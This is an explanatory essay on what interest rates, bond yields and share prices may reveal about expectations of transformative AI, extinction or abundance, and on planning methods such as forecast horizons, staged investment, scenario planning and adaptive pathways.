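The real interest rate, r, is the return on lending after inflation. Consider a woman who spends c₀ this year and expects to spend c₁ next year. As in the two-period model of saving, an extra pound is worth c^(−θ) to her, so it is worth less the more she already spends. If she lends £1 for a year, she gets back e^r pounds, and she discounts next year's enjoyment by her impatience, ρ. She has lent the right amount when

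c₀^(−θ) = e^(−ρ) × e^r × c₁^(−θ)

The left side is what a pound is worth to her now, and the right side is what the repayment will be worth next year. If her spending grows at a rate g, c₁ equals c₀ × e^g, and the equation simplifies to

r = ρ + θg

With an impatience of 1 per cent, a θ of 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If everybody instead expects growth of 30 per cent, they expect to be much richer next year and would rather borrow than lend. The rate then has to rise to 31 per cent before enough of them will lend.

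Expected extinction has a similar effect. If there is a yearly chance h that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment, h adds to impatience, as the hazard of death did in Yaari's model:

r = ρ + h + θg

A 10 per cent annual risk of extinction would raise the interest rate from 3 to 13 per cent. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) call extinction "doom" and growth so fast that nothing is scarce "bliss". In their model, the two affect asset prices identically, because an extra pound is worth nothing after either.

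Uncertainty works in the opposite direction, because people who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor save as a precaution. If growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the equation gains a term:

r = ρ + h + θg − ½θ²σ²

With a θ of 2, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points lowers the rate by 2 points. News that made people both more hopeful and less certain could leave the rate unchanged.

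The effect on long bonds is also smaller than these figures suggest if doom or bliss is possible but not certain. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in T years, and there is a chance p that doom or bliss will arrive before then. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yield, the yearly return that buyers demand, rises by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of doom or bliss before repayment | Rise in a ten-year yield | Rise in a thirty-year yield |
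|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A one-in-five chance of a singularity within thirty years would matter enormously, but it would add less than one percentage point to the thirty-year yield. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move the yield by as much.

### The argument from low rates

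Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning in a post of January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, although either kind of transformative AI should make them high. Either markets had combined the available information well and transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. If the first explanation was right, bond prices implied that AGI was unlikely by 2043 and for some time afterwards. They developed the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

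The argument requires interest rates to follow growth in practice. Earlier studies had found only a modest relationship, or a negative one. According to the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Chow and his co-authors have tested this by comparing countries. The latest version of their paper, from June 2026, finds that medium-term real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where faster growth later occurs. The earlier studies had used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both.

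This makes the first step of the argument more credible. But countries' growth rates usually differ by a few percentage points, so the comparison can't show what would happen if people expected growth of 30 per cent.

The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose by roughly one percentage point between January 2023 and the end of 2025. In the simple model, yields would rise by that much if investors had at first ruled out both doom and bliss and now saw a 26 per cent chance of one of them within thirty years. The rise could also mean that investors had become less willing to lend to a government with large deficits. Forecasters' dates for AGI moved much further over the same period. Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations in an interview recorded in March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic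 Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Andrews and Farboodi mention one version of this problem, which arises in models where growth brings new kinds of goods. If growth only meant more bread and bigger houses, an extra pound would soon be worth little to somebody who already had plenty. But if AI produced a treatment for dementia in 2045, a family might want money more then than it does now. People would save for the new goods, and interest rates could stay low even though everyone expected rapid growth.

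### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how government bond yields changed when news about AI arrived. They used government bonds because AI has no direct effect on what these bonds promise to pay. A chipmaker's shares can rise just because investors expect it to sell more chips, but a change in bond yields could reflect beliefs about the whole economy.

Their first version covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points). The 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. On average, yields still fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities (times until repayment) and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a twenty-year bond with a single final payment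 by about 2 per cent.

Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether they would have found a similar fall on arbitrary dates. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. In another, they kept the releases in order and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The second test allowed for companies responding to one another's releases, but it excluded releases after 7 July 2025 because the shifts required later data.

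They also classed each release as good or bad news about the speed of progress, based on whether the median forecast on Metaculus's AGI question, the one that includes the model car, moved earlier or later around that date. Seventeen releases counted as good news and thirteen as bad. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if AI releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A smaller probability is stronger evidence of an effect.

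| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Good news | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Bad news | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence that yields fall around good news is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one. A fall is surprising because, under the basic equation, expectations of faster growth should raise yields.

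If the basic model is right, investors responded to each release by expecting less growth, a smaller chance of doom or bliss, or both. With a θ of 2, the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the equation multiplies growth by θ. Over thirty releases, the fall in expected growth would total 1.47 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Investors are unlikely to have concluded from three years of AI progress that the economy would nearly stop growing. Andrews and Farboodi also find these numbers surprisingly large and regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

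Changes in beliefs about doom or bliss can't explain the whole fall in yields. Doom would make both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds worthless, so a change in its probability alone should move the prices of two such bonds with the same maturity date by the same proportion. At longer maturities, the ordinary bonds rose more in price, so investors may also have come to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

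The study has other weaknesses. Sixteen of the thirty dates fall in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders' early access to the models might explain this, although METR had GPT-4.5 for only seven days before the public did. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4 and the first Claude in March 2023. The results were similar when any one date was left out, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made them statistically insignificant. Shares in Nvidia, which makes chips for several AI companies, mostly moved no more than around random dates, which is odd if investors learned something important from the releases.

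It is also odd that bad news did not raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 around the good ones. But forecasters were almost certain of the answer by late 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

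A follow-up by Daniel Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separates open models, which anyone can download and run, from closed ones, which companies keep to themselves. Yields fell around closed releases, as Andrews and Farboodi report, but rose around open ones. Investors may expect open models to spread the benefits of AI more widely, which would matter if interest rates depend on who gains.

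### Whose growth sets the rate

The g in r = ρ + θg is the growth bond buyers expect in their own spending. If AI makes the economy grow by 11 per cent a year but bond buyers expect their spending to shrink by 1 per cent a year, the interest rate is zero when impatience (ρ) is 1 per cent and θ is 1.

The economist Caleb Maresca built a model along these lines, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) includes its abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 per cent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may lose wages and miss the gains. They want to save for a poorer future, so they accept a very low return.

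Maresca had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, which models households saving to win a larger share of future AI labour. If AI labour is allocated in proportion to wealth, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10 and 16 per cent before any breakthrough, compared with about 3 per cent if wealth does not affect the allocation.

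More saving normally lowers interest rates, but in this model both rise because a household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns when the breakthrough comes, and bonds don't count as capital. A machine therefore gives its owner a claim on future AI labour as well as an income. A bond gives only an income, so nobody will hold it unless it pays much more interest. Households buy so many machines that the income from each falls, while the interest rate on bonds rises.

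One-year real rates on US government bonds are far below 10 per cent. Maresca took his probabilities from forecasters who follow the subject closely, but most savers may not expect transformative AI soon. The assumption about bonds may also be wrong, because people who expected a breakthrough could sell bonds and buy shares. It is risky to read much into interest rates, because people lose wages to AI in both models, yet rates rise in one and fall in the other.

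Rates could also fall if the gains from AI went mainly to rich people, who save a larger share of their income. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Ricardo Caballero in which this extra saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI. In that case, lower yields wouldn't mean that anyone expected to become poorer.

Another explanation is that AI makes it easier for the US government to pay its debts. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (April 2026), Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig start from official budget estimates. If productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the reverse effect, leaving more money for bondholders. The economists calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would add $1.3 trillion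 to the value of government debt and, if markets fully allowed for it, lower yields by about 70 basis points.

On that estimate, the 9-basis-point fall they find over fifteen days around 17 AI releases would need only about 0.013 points of extra growth, a plausible amount. The estimate is rough, because their notes give 101 basis points for the same case. They admit that Congress could use the extra revenue to cut taxes, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. If investors thought the government had become safer, the cost of insuring against its default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in five-year insurance contracts.

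Investment data point towards high expectations. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the firms risk bankruptcy unless they can expect profits to grow accordingly. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected economic growth with large uncertainty. But the spending reflects the bets of managers at a few companies, who could be wrong or could be spending mainly to keep up with one another.

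Professional investors and policymakers also disagree about whether AI will lower interest rates. The asset manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower them in the medium term, even if it raises growth later. The chair of the US Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, believes AI could make room for lower rates by reducing inflation, according to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026).

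### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares don't necessarily show that investors are optimistic, because people also buy assets that pay out when their lives go badly. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares for this reason. According to the preface, AI generated the rest of the paper. Software agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote and tested drafts in a loop, and Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, chose the best of five and corrected a few errors by hand.

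In the model, the singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by a quarter. At the same time, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. Their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends become 1.2 times as large. The model uses a risk aversion of 4, so an extra pound is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its spending falls, and AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money.

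Households can't fully insure themselves against a singularity, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry privately and don't sell their stakes on the stock market. Publicly traded AI shares are the best protection available, so households bid up their price. If the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much per pound of dividends as other shares. The premium is smaller if the singularity might cause extinction, because the shares can't protect households that don't survive.

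The size of the premium is less certain than its direction. The factor of two comes from a numerical calculation, but the paper's simplified formula gives a factor of nearly six with the same inputs and no extinction risk. Chen also warns that the proposition about whether households would want to block AI development is incorrect as written, though the error doesn't affect the argument about share prices.

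An investor therefore can't tell how much of an AI share's high price comes from hope of profits and how much from fear of losing wages. A software engineer might buy shares in a company whose AI could replace her because she expects the company to profit, because she wants to offset the wages she could lose, or for both reasons.

### What a company is worth

A share's price depends mostly on profits many years away, so even a small yearly chance of disruption can make a large difference. Suppose a company will pay its owners an amount C next year, and the payment then grows by 3 per cent a year for ever. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the company is worth

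C / (0.08 − 0.03) = 20 × C

Payments after year ten make up (1.03/1.08)^10, or 62 per cent, of the company's value.

Now suppose that there is also a 5 per cent chance each year, starting with the first, that the business becomes worthless. Each payment arrives only if the company has survived until then, so its value is

0.95 × C / (1.08 − 0.95 × 1.03) = 9.4 × C

The company has lost more than half its value, although it will probably make next year's payment as planned. Payments after year ten now account for 37 per cent of the total, or (0.95 × 1.03/1.08)^10.

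Somebody who knew only the company's price couldn't infer the 5 per cent, because several other beliefs also imply a price of 9.4 times next year's planned payment.

| Belief | Date it implies |
|---|---|
| The business has a 5% chance of becoming worthless each year | None, but the average wait is 20 years |
| The business will certainly end after a little over 13 years | Year 13 |
| The business will survive, but its payments will shrink by 2.7% a year | None |
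| The business will survive and grow by 3% a year, but investors want a return of 13.7% | None |
| There is a 53% chance that the business is about to become worthless, and otherwise nothing has changed | Now |

Prices of other assets can rule out some of these explanations. If investors suddenly wanted a return of 13.7 per cent from every company, all shares would fall, so a fall limited to one industry probably has a different cause. A yearly risk of ruin is much harder to distinguish from a slow decline, because both affect the same company over many years.

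### Software shares and hundred-year bonds

Software shares fell sharply in early February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude model do legal and other office work. Customers had had only days to cancel, so investors must have been reacting mainly to profits they feared software companies would lose later. For example, if the share price of a company worth 20 times next year's payment to shareholders falls by 30 per cent, investors may now see a 2 per cent yearly chance that the company becomes worthless, or they may instead have cut their estimate of its long-term growth from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

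This is good evidence that investors consider the distant effects of AI, but either of those beliefs could be true without a Singularity. A law firm could replace its document software with a cheaper chatbot while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

Later that month, Citrini Research published an essay that imagined so many office workers losing their jobs to AI that consumer spending and the stock market collapsed. The Mercatus Center calls it "famous but flawed". Shares in some of the companies the essay mentioned fell, although it described a scenario and reported no new facts. Prices can move because many investors start thinking about a possibility at the same time, even if nothing has made it more likely.

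Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sold a hundred-year sterling bond that month. Investors could buy it without expecting courts and currencies to last a century, because the later payments add little to its value today. If a hundred-year bond pays 6 per cent a year and investors discount it at the same rate, the first thirty years of interest account for 83 per cent of its value. The final repayment of £100 is worth only about 29p today.

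A buyer who expected every financial contract to become worthless after thirty years would still pay £83 for such a bond. She might pay the full £100 if she planned to sell it within a few years to somebody less worried. The borrower's motives are also unclear, because a company that expected money to become useless would gladly agree to repay its debts in a hundred years.

### Looking for a date in bond yields

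Governments sell bonds of many lengths, which in principle could help to date the Singularity. Suppose a ten-year bond has a real yield of 2 per cent and a twenty-year bond has one of 3 per cent, and each makes a single payment at the end. The longer bond then has to return 4 per cent a year in its second decade. In the simple model, investors could expect a 2 per cent chance of doom or bliss each year of that decade, or about 18 per cent over the whole decade. With a θ of 2, they could instead expect the economy to grow one percentage point faster than in the first decade.

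Lenders usually want a higher return for tying up their money for longer, which could also explain the difference. Worries about inflation or government debt could contribute too. Economists would have to subtract these effects to find the part due to AI, and an error of half a percentage point would be as large as the effect they were looking for.

The yields that Andrews and Farboodi studied don't indicate a date either. If AI releases mainly changed investors' views of when doom or bliss would come, yields on bonds maturing before then should hardly move, and yields on longer bonds should move more. Instead, around good-news releases, yields on ordinary bonds fell by similar amounts at all maturities, and yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities.

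An upper limit on what investors expect is easier to infer from yields. Suppose the thirty-year real yield is 2.6 per cent and would be at least 1 per cent without any prospect of doom or bliss. That prospect then adds at most 1.6 points, so investors put the chance of either within thirty years at no more than about 38 per cent. Even this limit depends on the simple model, because the chance they assign could be higher if AI also lowers yields by making bondholders expect to become poorer.

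The limit also applies only to what investors believe, and they have little reason to correct each other's mistakes about a catastrophe. Suppose a fund manager is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2035, while everyone else ignores the possibility. She can borrow thirty-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price if yields rise. For a bond with a single final payment, a rise in yield from 2 to 3 per cent would cut the price by 26 per cent. If other investors come to share her view in 2030, she makes a large profit and has five years to spend it before the date she expects superintelligence to arrive.

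If other investors change their minds only when superintelligence arrives, an investor who has bet against bonds must pay to borrow them for years. By the time she wins the bet, there may be nobody left to pay her or to spend the money. She would do better to spend her savings now, but one person's spending would hardly affect the interest rate. A transition that most investors could see coming might therefore change prices years in advance, whereas a sudden catastrophe might not affect them until it happened.

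## How to plan without a date

Bond yields and share prices don't give a date for the Singularity, but many decisions don't need one. A baker ordering flour for this week can ignore whatever happens after she sells the bread, even if nobody can predict it. Her prediction horizon, which is how far ahead she can see, may shrink as change speeds up, but how far ahead she needs to see depends on the decision.

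In operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, warehouses and the like, a forecast horizon is a point far enough ahead that nothing a planner could learn about the time after it would change her best decision today. The term describes how far ahead she needs to look, not how good her forecasts are.

### How far ahead a planner needs to see

The idea came from factory scheduling. In *Production Planning Over Time*, Modigliani and Hohn (1955) considered a manager who knows how much a factory must deliver in each future period and wants to keep costs as low as possible. Under certain conditions, and especially if storage is expensive compared with production, the best plan splits into stretches of time, and the best schedule for each stretch depends only on the deliveries due within it.

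Suppose a factory can make 100 sledges a month for £20 each, and any number more in overtime for £26 each. Storing a sledge costs £1 a month. A sledge made in ordinary hours and stored for four months costs £24, so building up stock before a busy December is cheaper than using overtime. A sledge stored for eight months costs £28, so it would be cheaper to make it in overtime when it's needed. Orders more than six months away therefore can't affect how many sledges the factory should make this month, and this month's schedule would still be right if the Singularity ended demand for sledges in seven months' time.

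*Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons* (Bès and Sethi, 1988) extended the idea to a wide class of decisions under uncertainty. In its framework, year T is a forecast horizon for the current forecast if one decision today is best under every forecast that matches the current one up to year T, however much those forecasts differ afterwards.

In an example from Sethi and Sorger's *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*, how far ahead a factory should forecast depends on what it learns about near-term demand. The factory can make 0, 1 or 3.5 units in each period, and forecasts cost more the further ahead they reach. It should first buy a forecast of demand in the current period. If demand will be 3 units, it should make 3.5 and buy no more forecasts. If demand will be only 1 unit, it should also buy a forecast for the next period, and in one case for the period after that. Once the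 current period is over, the factory decides again how far ahead to forecast.

Sethi and Sorger also allow for a date beyond which no forecast exists at any price. Their model doesn't apply to this case, so they turn to the theory of forecast horizons. Vinge's wall would be such a date. A planner whose forecast horizon falls before the wall can choose as well as someone who sees past it.

Technological surprises don't necessarily lengthen the forecast horizon. *Planning Horizon Procedures for Machine Replacement Models* shows that a firm can decide whether to replace a machine with much less than a complete forecast of future technology, even while better machines keep appearing. Hopp and Nair (1991), in *Timing replacement decisions under discontinuous technological change*, studied a case more like the Singularity, in which the firm doesn't know when the new technology will arrive. Their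 procedure adds to the forecast a little at a time and, in some situations, provably uses as little of it as possible. But they assume the firm already knows what the future machine will cost, and nobody knows that about superintelligence.

### When there is no forecast horizon

*Forecast Horizons for Production Planning with Stochastic Demand* (Garcia and Smith, 1997) gives a test for whether a planner has looked far enough ahead. The planner works out this year's best production twice, once assuming no demand after year T and once assuming the highest possible demand and costs after year T. If the answers agree, nothing after year T matters to this year's decision. If they differ, the planner moves T one year later and repeats the test.

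The test requires no probabilities for the years after T, so it appeals to anyone worried about the Singularity. It is certain to finish under Garcia and Smith's assumptions that demand has a ceiling, that money is discounted, and that higher demand never makes it best to produce less. A Singularity could break the first and third assumptions, because there may be no obvious ceiling on what people or machines would buy, and no single scale that ranks futures from worst to best.

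Discounting helps only while the stakes grow more slowly than the discount rate. Suppose one design for a harbour saves a town £20 million now. A rival design saves nothing for many years, but might then save up to £5 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, applied continuously, any savings from the rival after year T are worth at most

(5 / 0.05) × e^(−0.05T) = 100 × e^(−0.05T)

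million pounds today. This falls below £20 million after about 32 years. If the rival saves nothing before then, the town can reject it without knowing anything about later decades. If the possible savings grew by 7 per cent a year instead, each year would count for more than the one before, and no date would be far enough away.

Irreversible decisions cause a different problem. Smith and Bean (1993) found that a class of planning problems with no end date can be solved only if a planner who has followed the best plan can still get close to where any other plan would have taken her, at a cost that shrinks towards zero. A factory that has made too many sledges can make fewer next month, but a council that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the village back. The council therefore has to consider whether people will want the village in 2080 before construction starts.

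Most of this research concerns factories and warehouses, as *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* shows in its classification of more than 200 papers. The research is good evidence that ordinary business decisions can be made without a date for the Singularity, but it is much weaker evidence for decisions about power stations, nuclear waste or laws on who may own machines.

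### The value of keeping options open

A planner who can't predict far enough ahead to make an irreversible decision may be able to make a smaller one first. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed the choice between preserving a wilderness and developing it before anyone knows how much people will value it. A planner who expects to learn more should be readier to preserve the wilderness than one who ignores that possibility, because it can still be developed later but can't be restored once it has been.

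Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the planner is uncertain, can't undo the commitment and will learn something by waiting.

Suppose a company is considering a plant that costs £100 million. The plant will return £150 million if present conditions last, but only £20 million if new technology overturns them within five years. The company could instead build in stages, paying £40 million now and another £70 million later only if conditions have lasted. The staged plant returns £140 million if conditions last and £15 million if they don't. All figures are present values, and the table gives the profit or loss in millions of pounds.

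| Choice | Conditions last | Upheaval within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole plant now | 150 − 100 = 50 | 20 − 100 = −80 |
| Build in stages | 140 − 40 − 70 = 30 | 15 − 40 = −25 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance of upheaval, the expected profit is 50 − 130p from the whole plant and 30 − 55p from the staged one. Staging gives up £20 million if conditions last and saves £55 million if they don't, so it is the better choice when p is greater than

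20 / (20 + 55) = 27 per cent

Above about 55 per cent, the staged plant also loses money on average, and the company should build nothing.

The company therefore needs to know only whether p is below, between or above the two thresholds. If the hazard of upheaval is constant, staging is best for anybody whose median date is between about 4.4 and 11 years away. Two directors with median dates five and ten years away would both choose it. The five-year limit in the example comes from the time the plant takes to earn its money, so the company can set it without a forecast about AI.

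Staging helps only if the company learns about the upheaval before it makes the second payment. If it had to pay the £70 million before it knew, the staged plant would lose £95 million in an upheaval and do worse than the whole plant in both columns of the table.

Uncertainty isn't always a reason to wait. *When is it better to wait for a new version?* models a firm that invests in every version of a new technology as it appears, and finds that doubt about whether future versions will be available may lead the firm to invest sooner. A company that puts off replacing its computers until superintelligence arrives could still be using the old ones in twenty years.

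### Scenario planning and Vinge's symptoms

The plant example has two futures and one unknown probability. A pension fund or a government must consider many more futures, and may not be able to list them all. Vinge's answer was scenario planning. In *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (2005), he told an audience of computing professionals not to trust an extrapolated trend, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection.

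The method starts with the most important uncertainty. For Vinge, this was what would happen to the exponential improvement in computer hardware, and he based three of his four futures on it.

- **Collapse.** Every semiconductor fails at once, and a civilisation that has put chips in everything stops working.
- **Levelling off.** Engineers can't manage software above a certain complexity, hardware stops improving for lack of a use, and programmers maintain old code for ever.
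- **Continued growth.** Hardware improves for long enough to produce superhuman minds, and the Singularity follows.

In Vinge's fourth future, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. This scenario doesn't depend on a curve of hardware progress. In his replies to the 1998 commentaries, Vinge saw an advantage in keeping to three or four scenarios, along with a few wildcards.

The planner then tests her plan in each future and looks for changes that make it less likely to fail. A hospital that depends entirely on computers does well if hardware keeps improving and very badly if hardware collapses, so the hospital might keep some equipment that works without chips.

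Finally, she lists symptoms, early observations that would show which future is approaching. Vinge's main symptom was that people would begin to build very large software systems with unpredictable, biological methods instead of engineering each part, and would trust the results with people's lives. If that happened, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. He also suggested watching whether the best research groups still had severe shortages of scientists and engineers, and whether people who lost their jobs to technology stayed out of work instead of moving to new industries.

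In his 2007 talk, Vinge listed signs that the singularity would not happen. Software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would stop wanting faster hardware that nobody could use, so manufacturers would slow down even though physics still allowed improvement. Simple products such as data storage would be the last to stagnate.

Developers now train the most capable AI systems on examples instead of writing out each step, and often can't predict what the systems will do. That is close to Vinge's main symptom. It makes his Singularity scenario more credible but doesn't help date it, because we can't tell from it how much further the systems have to go. The unemployment symptom will probably appear late, because workers must be out of work for some time before anyone can tell whether they will stay unemployed. Vinge also accepted that some software disasters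 would happen even on the way to a Singularity, so a single failure is poor evidence for or against one.

He admitted that scenarios don't cover every surprise, and hoped only that they would leave people more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision". The method also has no rule for choosing between a plan that does well in three futures and one that does tolerably in all four. A planner who finds one story vivid may give it too much weight.

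### Scenarios from a central bank and elsewhere

In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, published an article that included the singularity among its scenarios. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, shows four paths for American output per person up to 2050. The first continues the growth of about 1.9 per cent a year since 1870, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to that rate for a decade. The third, for a benign singularity, rises steeply, and the fourth, for extinction, falls to zero. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that Wynne and Derr revised their article in November.

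Wynne and Derr, writing in their own names and not the bank's, saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. They considered the extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth more reasonable, which over ten years would make people about 3 per cent richer than on the old trend. The 0.3 points was the lowest figure in a range from economists at Goldman Sachs, whose median estimate of 1.5 points would make people about 16 per cent richer. The chart therefore leaves out most outcomes between a small improvement and the end of scarcity, the outcomes for which many pension funds and finance ministries would most need a scenario.

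Richey complains in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines don't come from a model. A scenario without a model can still expose a weakness in a plan. But a finance ministry would need to know what happens to wages, tax revenue and interest rates in each scenario, and the lines show only output.

Other organisations have published more detailed scenarios. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, compares a "Tool World" of specialised AI systems with an "Agent World" in which AGI may emerge, and simulates both from 2025 to 2045. It stresses that neither is a prediction. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, estimate how three levels of AI progress would affect wages, unemployment and workers' share of income. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme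 one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15 per cent a year. The institute belongs to a company that sells AI, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of scenarios. Readers can, however, compare the figures with official statistics each year.

The economist Arnold Kling applied the method to public finance about twenty years ago. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* describes his four futures, which depend on whether AGI succeeds and whether the US government cuts pensions and health benefits. In one of them, output per person in 2025 would be more than five times what it was when he wrote, and the country could easily afford its promises without cuts. That required growth of more than 8 per cent a year. By the Foundation's figures, output per person rose from about $44,000 in 2005 to about $70,000, well short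 of doubling. Because Kling had named a figure and a year, a government counting on this future could have seen long before 2025 that growth was too slow to reach it.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more systematic method, robust decision making, for cases in which people can't agree on the odds. The analyst starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. She tests it in a computer model against hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions. She then looks for conditions that the failures share, changes the plan to protect it against those conditions, and runs the model again. Finally, the decision makers compare what each version costs with the failures it prevents.

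One common way to score a plan is by its regret, the difference between its result in a given future and the best result any available plan could have achieved there. In the plant example, building the whole plant has a regret of £80 million in an upheaval, because the company could have built nothing. Building nothing has a regret of £50 million if conditions last. Building in stages has a regret of £20 million if conditions last and £25 million in an upheaval. A company that wants to minimise its largest possible regret would build in stages, and it could decide this without estimating p.

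This answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose she adds a boom in which the whole plant returns £260 million and the staged one £180 million. Their profits are then £160 million and £70 million, so the staged plant's maximum regret rises to £90 million. The whole plant now has the smallest maximum regret, at £80 million, even if the boom has only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The Singularity makes this weakness worse, because an analyst can always imagine a more extreme future. She also has to write equations for each one. If she assumes that courts will enforce contracts in all ten thousand futures, she will never discover that the plan depends on courts. The method works best for finding which ordinary assumptions a plan relies on. People can then debate whether those assumptions are safe.

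### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Robust decision making can still end in a single plan for the whole period. Planners who use adaptive pathways instead map out several possible plans and the points at which they can switch between them. The British government's plan for flood defences on the Thames estuary, for example, sets out different options for different rises in sea level, and officials keep measuring the water to judge when to choose between them.

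The planner first works out the conditions under which her present policy would fail. Next, she lists the policies she could switch to at that point and rules out any first step that would block too many of them. She then chooses a signpost, an observation that will trigger the change, and sets it early enough to leave time to act.

Suppose a town needs five years to build a college and retrain its office workers, and wants to have finished before machines do 32 per cent of the town's office work. If the machines' share doubles every D years and the town needs L years to react, it has to start when the share reaches

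trigger = 32 per cent × 2^(−L/D)

| Time the machines' share takes to double | Share at which the town must start |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 16% |
| 2 years | 5.7% |
| 1 year | 1% |
| 6 months | 0.03% |

The town can plan without knowing the year in which machines will reach 32 per cent, but it needs a fair idea of how fast their share is growing. If growth speeds up after the town has set its trigger, the college will open too late. The town also has to allow for delays in the statistics. If the figures are a year out of date and the share doubles every year, it has to start when the published figure is 0.5 per cent.

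Very low triggers also cause false alarms. In a town with 10,000 office jobs, a share of 0.03 per cent is three workers, and one firm trying out a new program could produce it. The town would soon run out of money if it built a college each time this happened. Adaptive pathways suit changes that are slow compared with the response, such as a rising sea, and they become less useful as the speed of the change approaches that of the response.

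### Precautions before any signal

The most serious objection to signposts is that superintelligence might arrive too fast for anyone to respond. Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may leave time to plan, from a "hard takeoff", which takes a few days or even hours. In the 2008 interview that Orban published, he said that people's actions clearly matter to the outcome, especially if the transition takes years. In a hard takeoff, the planned response might be useless within days of the trigger being met.

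A precaution against a hard takeoff therefore has to be in place before any signal. Deciding whether to take it still doesn't require a date. Suppose a hospital can spend £200,000 on paper records and training that would let it run for a month without computers, and that this would prevent £10 million of harm if its systems failed without warning. The precaution is worth its cost if the chance of such a failure, over the time the training stays useful, is more than

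200,000 / 10,000,000 = 2 per cent

People who disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent can agree to buy it.

Vinge suggested a precaution of this kind in 2005. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who build equipment without semiconductors, because their skills might save civilisation, though not many lives, if every chip failed. Nobody could start training them after the failure, because the manuals would be on computers that no longer worked.

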